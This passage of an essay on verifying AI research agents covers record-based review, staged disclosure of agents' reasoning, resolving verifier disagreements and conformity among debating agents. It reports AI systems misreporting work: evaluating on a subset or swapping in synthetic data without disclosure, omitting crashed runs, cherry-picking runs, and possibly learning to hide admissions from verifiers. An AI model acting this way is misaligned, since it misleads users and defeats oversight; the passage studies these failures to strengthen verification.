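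The same study shows how little a paper can reveal about its data. In one run, the researchers had secretly flipped 30% of the labels, which put the theoretical limit on accuracy at 70%. The system reported 71.0%. Its code showed that it had evaluated its method on only part of the dataset, but it didn't disclose this in its paper. In another run, the system replaced the supplied data with synthetic data, also without disclosing it. According to the log, it did this to make training or prototyping faster.

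### Checking the report against the record

Record-based review gives the verifier the plan, the log and the result files but not the working reasoning. The reviewer in Claude Science works roughly this way. Anthropic's examples of what it checks for include a result the agent reported as computed when nothing ran, a value that contradicts its source file, and an unfinished step of the approved plan. It also looks for conclusions the method doesn't support and citations that don't back up the claim.

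In the 24-run case, the reviewer should find the four missing runs when it checks for unfinished steps, and it should reject "across datasets" as an unsupported conclusion. But it doesn't judge the choice of method or rerun analyses, so it couldn't determine whether the last checkpoints would be a fair substitute for the crashed runs.

The reviewer is also only partly separated from the agent's reasoning, because it rereads Claude's recent responses, in which the agent may have repeated the explanation from its notes.

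A result selected from several runs is harder for such a reviewer to catch than a missing step. If a report gives only the best of ten runs, that run's score still matches its file, so a check that looks up each reported number will pass it. The misattributed numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced create a similar problem. To catch selection, the reviewer has to ask how many other runs used the same settings and what they scored. Users can add these questions to the reviewer's instructions. Anthropic states that added criteria apply to every review and can't weaken the built-in checks.

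A verifier that has the record may also overlook what is missing from it. assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting* describes a test in which agents received a finished reorganization of a real program and the log of the session in which it was supposedly written and approved. The researchers had removed one check that the old program performed. When the code had only been moved to new files, agents restored the check in all 36 sessions. When the new code was a 2,782-line rewrite, they restored it in 8 of 74 sessions.

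This may be because moved code lets an agent match each old piece with a new one, while a full rewrite doesn't. The study didn't isolate this factor, but agents also restored the check in all 11 sessions where the rewrite kept each old check as a single matching rule. If this explanation is right, the form of a plan matters, because a verifier can tick off 24 runs listed by name but has nothing to match if the plan only says to "run enough repetitions".

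Verifiers with the same files can also differ in strictness. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge audit 30 of the agent-written papers from *Into the Unknown*, using the benchmark's official instructions and grading code. The second judge passed twice as many papers as the official one. The two judges ran different models and had different restrictions on file access, and either difference could explain the result.

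Finally, record-based review needs a plan worth checking the work against, but research plans change for good reasons. An agent that learns something from its tenth experiment should be free to change the eleventh. Waks and Glocker propose approving the rules for changing course instead of a fixed sequence of steps. The rules set which decisions the agent may make, when it must stop, and how it may add or drop runs. Anything else needs new approval or becomes an exploratory study with weaker claims. Their software implements only part of this proposal.

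For a search like the one in InnovationEval, one rule could be that every rerun of a setting counts toward that setting's average. This would not limit how widely the agent could explore, but repeating the same run would no longer raise its expected score. Waks and Glocker acknowledge that rules of this kind have a weakness, since an agent rewarded for following its plan could propose narrow studies that are easy to complete.

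### Opening the reasoning last

Under staged disclosure, a verifier first examines the plan and the record and commits to a verdict. It then reads the agent's reasoning notes and may change the verdict, but it has to log each change and the evidence for it. This lets the verifier use evidence in the notes without letting it influence the first verdict.

Forensic science has a similar procedure called linear sequential unmasking. It requires a fingerprint examiner to analyze the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's, because an examiner who studies the suspect's print first may start to see its features in a smudged crime-scene print. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, stresses that the aim is to put information in the best order, not to withhold it. The FBI laboratory put more emphasis on analyzing the crime-scene print first after it wrongly matched a fingerprint to an innocent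 man, Brandon Mayfield. The US Justice Department's inspector general had found that circular reasoning contributed to the error.

An expanded version of the procedure covers other kinds of evidence. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives its three criteria for what an expert should see first: low biasing power, high objectivity and high relevance. For a research agent, the individual scores and the run log do well on all three. The report is relevant but contains the agent's interpretation. The working reasoning may also be relevant, but it is the most likely to sway a verifier, so it should come last.

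The forensic standard is stricter than most AI review because it treats even the earlier conclusion as a source of bias. Dror describes an April 2024 ruling in which an Oregon court excluded evidence that a second firearms examiner had verified the first examiner's conclusions. The second examiner had known those conclusions before starting. A verifier that begins by reading an agent's report also knows the conclusions before checking them, so a strict version of staged disclosure would withhold the report too.

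| Stage | What the verifier opens | Entry in the log for the 24-run case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The plan, the run log and the 20 scores | Four of the new method's 12 runs crashed, so the data don't establish a gain |
| 2 | The report | The report claims a gain of 2.1 points without disclosing the crashes, and claims "across datasets" from one dataset |
| 3 | The working reasoning | The agent blames a memory fault, and the machine's error messages agree, so the crashes probably don't count against the method |

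In this example, the note helps the verifier understand the crashes but doesn't supply the missing scores. The gain remains unverified until someone repeats the four runs.

Forensic research provides strong evidence of the bias that the procedure addresses. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. It also describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners re-examined prints they had earlier judged to match. When the experimenters led them to think of a known erroneous match, the examiners were likely to change their verdict to "no match" or "cannot decide".

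In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) had 149 participants compare a perpetrator's face with those of three candidates that software had supposedly found. The researchers randomly paired the candidates with biographical details in one task and with confidence scores in another. Participants thought the perpetrator looked most like the candidate with the incriminating details or the high score.

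These experiments show that context sways people's judgments, but not how many errors sequential unmasking prevents or whether it would work for language models. In experiments on models, even simply giving the verifier the trajectory has had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues ran one of these experiments, but did not test a verifier that reads the trajectory after reaching a verdict.

Staged disclosure could also create a bias. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model changed its answer less often when it could see its first choice, so a verifier with its first verdict in context may keep that verdict even when the notes contain good evidence against it. A developer could guard against this by giving the notes and the record to another fresh session, without the first verdict, and comparing the two sessions' verdicts.

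The log of changes needs a rule for what counts as a reason for a change. A sensible rule would require the verifier to check the record before softening its verdict because of a note that makes the work look better, such as the memory-fault note. A note that makes the work look worse, such as Fable 5's remark about fishing for checkpoints, would justify reopening an approved result at once, because an agent has little reason to invent a fault in its own work.

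The second part of the rule depends on agents continuing to record such admissions in their notes. Waks and Glocker warn that an agent can learn to exploit any signal used to improve it. If developers reward agents according to verdicts based partly on their notes, agents may learn to omit the admissions while still repeating the runs. Developers can reduce this risk by not basing training rewards on what the verifier finds in the notes, and by not treating the absence of an admission as evidence that the work is sound.

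## What to do when the verifier disagrees

The verifier may still disagree with the research agent after reading the report, the record and the agent's notes. In the invented 24-run case, the agent could reply that a memory fault caused the four crashes and that the 2.1-point gain stands. Someone then has to settle the disagreement or pass it on to the reader.

### What would settle it

It helps to sort disagreements by what would end them.

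| Disagreement about | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A number | The agent reports an average of 74.0, and the verifier gets 72.3 from the same eight scores | Recompute it |
| A source | The agent cites a paper for the baseline's settings, and the verifier objects that the paper used different ones | Open the paper and read the passage |
| A choice of method | The agent leaves out the crashed runs, and the verifier would count them | State both results |
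| An interpretation | The agent concludes that the new method should replace the old one, and the verifier considers 2.1 points too little to justify the switch | State both readings |

Disagreements about numbers and sources have right answers, so the agent and the verifier should settle them before anyone reads the report.

The agent and the verifier can get different numbers because they use different analysis rules. Suppose the agent calculates an average of 74.0 for the new method. The verifier counts the last checkpoints of the crashed runs and gets 71.0, which turns the gain into a loss of 0.9 points. Recomputing confirms both averages, so the report should give both results and the rule behind each, unless the approved plan has a rule for crashed runs.

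A disagreement that seems to be about interpretation can sometimes be checked against the data. For example, if the verifier doubts the gain because chance could have produced it, the verifier can estimate the role of chance from the spread of the 20 scores.

In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) propose asking whether the evidence supports a reviewer's contested judgment, whether the judgment interprets the paper correctly, and whether the problem it raises is serious enough to justify its influence on the decision. If the disagreement remains, the editor can give the judgment less weight or ask the reviewer to clarify it.

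### Which disagreements matter

A disagreement is material if it would change the conclusion, its scope or a decision that rests on it. To test this, the verifier can write the conclusion twice, once assuming the agent is right on the disputed point and once assuming the verifier is. The disagreement isn't material if both versions would lead a reader to believe the same thing, apply it to the same cases and make the same decision. Anyone who doubts the verifier's judgment about materiality can compare the two versions.

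| Disagreement | If the verifier is right | Material? |
|---|---|---|
| The gain is 1.9 points, not 2.1 | The new method still wins | Only if a decision depends on the difference, such as a rule to adopt any method that gains two points |
| The report gives the wrong year for the baseline paper | The gain is the same | No |
| The agent took the baseline's settings from the wrong paper | The baseline may have run at a disadvantage | Yes |
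| One correction would lower the gain by 1.2 points and another by 1.0 | Each alone leaves a gain, but together they produce a loss of 0.1 | Yes, as a pair |
| The verifier can't confirm that the test questions were absent from the training data | The gain may come from memorized answers | Yes, until someone checks |

The first case shows why the plan should name the decision the research is meant to inform. If it doesn't, neither the agent nor the verifier can tell whether 0.2 points matter.

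Labeling a criticism "major" or "minor" is a poor substitute for this test. When the AI scientists' journal tested "minor" criticisms, a fifth of them overturned a headline conclusion.

### Why neither side should win by default

An experiment from September 2026 shows the drawbacks of always siding with the verifier because it is more independent, or always siding with the agent because it knows the work better. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Faizan Tanveer had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems with numerical answers. Three reviewers then each judged all 100 solutions. If a reviewer rejected a solution, the solver received the critique and could revise once.

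| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52% |
| The same model | 41 (85%) | 18 (35%) | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b, from another family | 27 (56%) | 1 (2%) | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model | 2 (4%) | 0 | 52% |

The same-model reviewer caught the most errors, but it also rejected a third of the right answers. The solver kept its answer after 15 of these 18 false rejections and changed to a wrong one after the other three. In one of those three cases, the solver had correctly counted 17 circles. The reviewer cited a theorem about triangles to argue that there must be fewer, and the solver changed its answer to 7.

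If the solver had always deferred to the verifier and given up all 18 right answers, accuracy would have been 43%, worse than with no review. If it had always kept its original answer, it would have missed the 12 corrections it made after criticism from gpt-oss-20b.

This was a pilot with one solver and one kind of problem. To stay within a provider's limits, Tanveer showed reviewers only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so they may have missed earlier mistakes or objected to steps they couldn't see. The limits also cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, and these counted as acceptances, so its true recall may be higher than 56% and its false-rejection rate higher than 2%. The difference in final accuracy between the two stronger reviewers could be due to chance (p = 0.238), but the difference in false rejections almost certainly isn't.

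The study calls the first arrangement self-review, but the reviewer received only the problem and the end of the solution. This is more like a fresh session of the same model than a second look in the original conversation, so a fresh context evidently doesn't prevent false rejections.

Even when the verifier is right to object, the solver often replaces its wrong answer with another wrong one. Of the 27 wrong answers that gpt-oss-20b rejected, the solver corrected 12, replaced 12 with different wrong answers and left three unchanged. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) found the same pattern in five models that debated or reviewed their answers to mathematics and science questions. When a model changed an answer, the new one was wrong in 53% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and the test. These were mostly older models such as GPT-4.1, and the researchers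 counted any changed answer as a detected error, even if the model had only made a mistake while recalculating.

A verifier's objection and its proposed correction need separate checks. For example, if the verifier shows that a reported figure of 74.0 doesn't follow from the scores, the agent should withdraw it, but shouldn't replace it with the verifier's own figure until someone has checked that too.

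### Criticism that changes nothing

An agent can also receive a correct objection and fail to act on it. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organizing agents on 4,181 olympiad problems, with the same model in every role. In the pipeline, a planner breaks down the problem, an executor solves it, and a reviewer sends back critiques. In the group discussion, three agents work on a shared answer and can submit it only if all three approve.

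| | Pipeline with reviewer | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful critiques that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Useful critiques that led to a right answer | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Right answers kept after a false alarm | 92% | 71% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline had a more precise reviewer than the group discussion but lower final accuracy. In one run, the reviewer supplied a corrected answer and the pipeline submitted the old one anyway. This resistance to critiques also protected the pipeline from false alarms, so making an agent accept critiques more readily would also make it act on more false ones. The group discussion also used about 50% more tokens, and its rules differ from the pipeline's in several ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that ignored critiques explain the gap in accuracy.

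To get the solver to act on critiques, Yang and colleagues required it to acknowledge each one in writing, but the share of useful critiques that changed the answer fell from 33.6% to 17.5%, and final accuracy fell to 82.5%. The solver could comply by mentioning the critique without changing its answer. Putting the critique directly into the solver's working context instead raised accuracy to 86.3%, slightly above the original pipeline, although useful critiques still changed the answer less often than in the original.

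A research agent that replies "noted" to a verifier's objection has not resolved it. The agent should either change the claim or give evidence against the objection, and someone should check which it did.

### How disagreements disappear

Some procedures remove a disagreement without settling it, and the simplest is averaging the verifiers' scores. Suppose three verifiers score the 24-run report out of ten, and the pipeline accepts any report that averages at least 6. Two verifiers overlook the crashed runs and give it 8, while the third finds them and gives it 3. The average is 6.3, so the report passes and its readers aren't told about the crashes.

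If the agent can keep rewriting a report until the verifier passes it, a flawed report can pass by chance, just as the best of many runs can look good by chance. If a verifier has a 20% chance of passing a flawed report on each independent reading, it will pass at least one of five versions with the same flaw 67% of the time. To prevent this, the first objection should stay open until somebody answers it with evidence, even if a later version passes.

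A summarizing agent can also drop or soften a verifier's dissent. For example, "Four of 12 runs are missing, so the gain is unverified" may become "reviewers raised minor questions about the runs". *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) tested a related risk by exposing a representative agent to pressure from its peers. The agent's accuracy fell as the opposing group grew, and also when the peers were more capable or argued at greater length. For the same reason, a summarizing agent could discount one verifier's short, correct objection when several long reviews oppose it. A conventional program can avoid this problem by copying material disagreements into the summary word for word.

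### Agents that give way to each other

Agents that read one another's answers may also abandon a correct objection. On the AI peer-review panel described earlier, the agents' ratings moved closer together after they read one another's answers, but no closer to the human ratings.

Agents switch answers partly because they know which answer is their own. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) studied five small and medium-sized models in debates where each agent saw one other agent's answer. On medical questions, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters switched to the other agent's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept its own in 19%. When the researchers removed the labels that showed which answer was its own, it switched in 51% and kept its own in 49%. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and test, agents favored the other agent's answer more when the labels were present.

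For the same model and questions, removing the labels cut the rate of switching from a right answer to a wrong one by 64%, but cut the rate of switching from a wrong answer to a right one by only 15%.

Agents also change their answers for reasons other than deference to peers. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, took questions on which five GPT-4o agents disagreed and asked each agent to reconsider without seeing the others' answers. The agents changed their answers 37% of the time. In the cases where an agent kept its answer, it switched to a peer's answer 29.3% of the time once it saw what the others had chosen. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

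The good and bad changes largely canceled out. Over all 4,900 questions, the group's majority vote was right 77.35% of the time whether agents reconsidered alone or read one another's full reasoning, but reading the reasoning took 57% more tokens.

*Debate or Vote*, another paper by Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), offers a mathematical reason for this. Suppose an agent's belief in the right answer is $p$, held with the weight of $A$ imaginary votes, $pA$ of them for the right answer. It then hears from $n$ peers, each of which is right with the same probability $p$. On average they add $pn$ votes for the right answer, so the agent's expected belief afterward is

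$$\frac{pA + pn}{A + n} = p$$

Debate can move individual agents toward or away from the right answer, but on average it leaves them where they started. This conclusion depends on the assumption that agents count answers and give right ones no more weight than wrong ones. Evidence can make that assumption false, because a log showing four crashes supports only one side. On seven tests with a small Qwen model, average accuracy was 72% for a single agent, 74% for the best form of debate and 77% for a simple vote without debate.

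Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, worked out when a correct minority can win. They asked each agent for a public answer and, in a separate query, for one that nobody else would see. In their model, an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway with probability $c$. If it does, it also adopts that answer privately with probability $a$. Agents that state their own view may reconsider when they see dissent, and $\gamma$ is the net rate at which this moves them toward the right answer. A small correct minority grows if open dissent corrects more agents than silence converts, so that $(1-c)\gamma > ca$. The highest rate of silence at which this can happen is

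$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}$$

One of the simulations uses $\gamma = 0.6$ and $a = 0.5$. These values give a $c^*$ of about 0.55, so the correct minority shrinks if dissenters hide their view more than 55% of the time.

In experiments with nine models, discussion helped less as silence rose above this threshold on three of four sets of tasks, and the pattern was unclear on the fourth. Telling agents to answer honestly made them hide their view less often, while telling them to value cohesion made them hide it more often. But when Mansuri and colleagues made agents always state their own answer, only one of four models gained more from discussion. Models that reason before answering also tended to share the evidence for their own answer and withhold clues that pointed to the right one.

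A pipeline can guard against some of this by saving each verifier's findings before any discussion, hiding who wrote what, and requiring every verifier to list the evidence on both sides. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests testing for conformity by comparing how often agents criticize work when alone and when in a group.

### A disagreement record

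Each disagreement that the agent and the verifier can't settle at once should get a written entry. In the 24-run case, where the agent defends leaving out the crashed runs, the entry could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The new method gains 2.1 points over the baseline |
| Research agent's position | The crashes had nothing to do with the method, so the average should leave those runs out |
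| Evidence for it | The machine's error messages report a memory fault |
| Verifier's position | The data do not establish a gain |
| Evidence for it | All four crashes hit the new method, and counting the last checkpoints gives a loss of 0.9 points |
| Effect on the conclusion | Material: if the verifier is right, the report can't claim a gain |
| What would settle it | Repeating the four runs on a working machine |
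| Closed by, and why | Still open |

Writing down the evidence can suggest a quick check. If a fault had struck four of the 24 jobs at random, the chance that all four belonged to the new method would be

$$\binom{12}{4} \Big/ \binom{24}{4} = \frac{495}{10{,}626} \approx 4.7\%$$

This pattern is a reason to doubt that the crashes were bad luck. But the agent may have run all the new method's jobs on the faulty machine, which would explain the pattern. The log should show which machine ran each job, so the verifier can check it before anyone starts new runs.

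While the entry is open, the report should disclose the crashes and give both results. Suppose the agent then repeats the four runs and they average 71.0. The new method's average over all 12 runs becomes 73.0, and the gain is 1.1 points. The user closes the entry and gives that result as the reason. The repeated runs confirm both the agent's claim that the method can finish them and the verifier's objection that the first report hadn't established a gain of 2.1 points.

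Either the agent or the verifier can close a logged disagreement about a number or a source by recomputing the number or quoting the passage. If the disagreement is about method or interpretation, the user should settle it or leave it open, because otherwise the agent or the verifier would be deciding a dispute it is part of.

Closed entries should stay in the record. Wang and colleagues recommend this for peer review, so that if a poorly supported judgment influenced a decision, both the judgment and its correction remain visible. Old entries also help later verifiers, as long as the verifiers form their own view before reading them. A verifier that can see how the agent answered an objection has less reason to repeat it. The AI journal's referees repeated objections to drafts that had already been corrected.

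### Dissent in US intelligence assessments

Intelligence agencies face a similar problem when some of them disagree with a joint assessment. The best-known case is the US National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 on Iraq. Its *Key Judgments* (2002) begin by asserting that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. The next sentence refers readers to an alternative view from INR, the State Department's intelligence bureau. INR doubted that the aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for uranium-enrichment centrifuges and thought they were far more likely to be for artillery rockets.

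This entry has most of what a disagreement record needs. It names the dissenting agency, gives its reasons, and has a pointer beside the disputed claim.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), the public version, released the same month, left out the dissents of INR, the Department of Energy and the Air Force, and used phrases such as "most analysts assess" where agencies disagreed. A reader could infer that somebody disagreed, but not who or why. It also presented some judgments as facts, for example by dropping "We assess that" from "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of chemical agents.

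The White House released excerpts of the classified text in July 2003, after the invasion. The Australian Parliament published an appendix that reprints them and underlines everything the public version omitted.

The National Intelligence University calls the estimate a flawed analysis and the search for the weapons fruitless. It says the estimate and the September 11 attacks prompted Congress to require evaluations of analytic quality in 2004. A directive on analytic standards followed in 2007. The current standards, listed on the *Objectivity* page of ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, call for analysts to bring "significant differences in analytical judgement" to their readers' attention.

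An AI agent could likewise record every dissent in a full research report and still mislead most readers by leaving them out of the abstract. But recording a dissent doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. Officials with access to the classified estimate could read INR's objection, and the main judgment still took precedence.

### How much the reader should see

One objection is that readers will stop paying attention if every report comes with a long list of disagreements. Verifiers can produce long lists. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, listed a median of 27 weaknesses per conference paper.

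Disagreements that pass the materiality test belong beside the claim they affect, including in the abstract if the claim appears there. The rest go into a log that anyone can open. In the 24-run case, readers would see the disagreements about the crashed runs and the phrase "across datasets" beside the affected claims, while a disagreement about a wrong publication year would stay in the log.

With a threshold, a verifier may misjudge what is material and leave a serious problem in the log. A person can check for this by reading a random sample of the entries. If 10% of the entries in a long log were material, a sample of 30 would miss all of them only about 4% of the time. A sample with no material entries is therefore good evidence that the share is below 10%, though a log of 200 entries could still contain more than a dozen material ones.

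The experiments on ignored critiques don't show where to set the threshold. Tanveer, Yang and colleagues, and Nilayam and colleagues all scored final answers against an answer key, with no human reader weighing an open disagreement. Wang and colleagues came closer when they tried their procedure on a borderline conference paper and gave the conflicting judgments to an experienced area chair. The chair found the decision neither clearly harder nor clearly easier, but this was only one person and one paper. A better test would give many readers the same flawed reports with either no disagreements, only the material ones, or all of them, and measure how often they decided correctly and how long they took.
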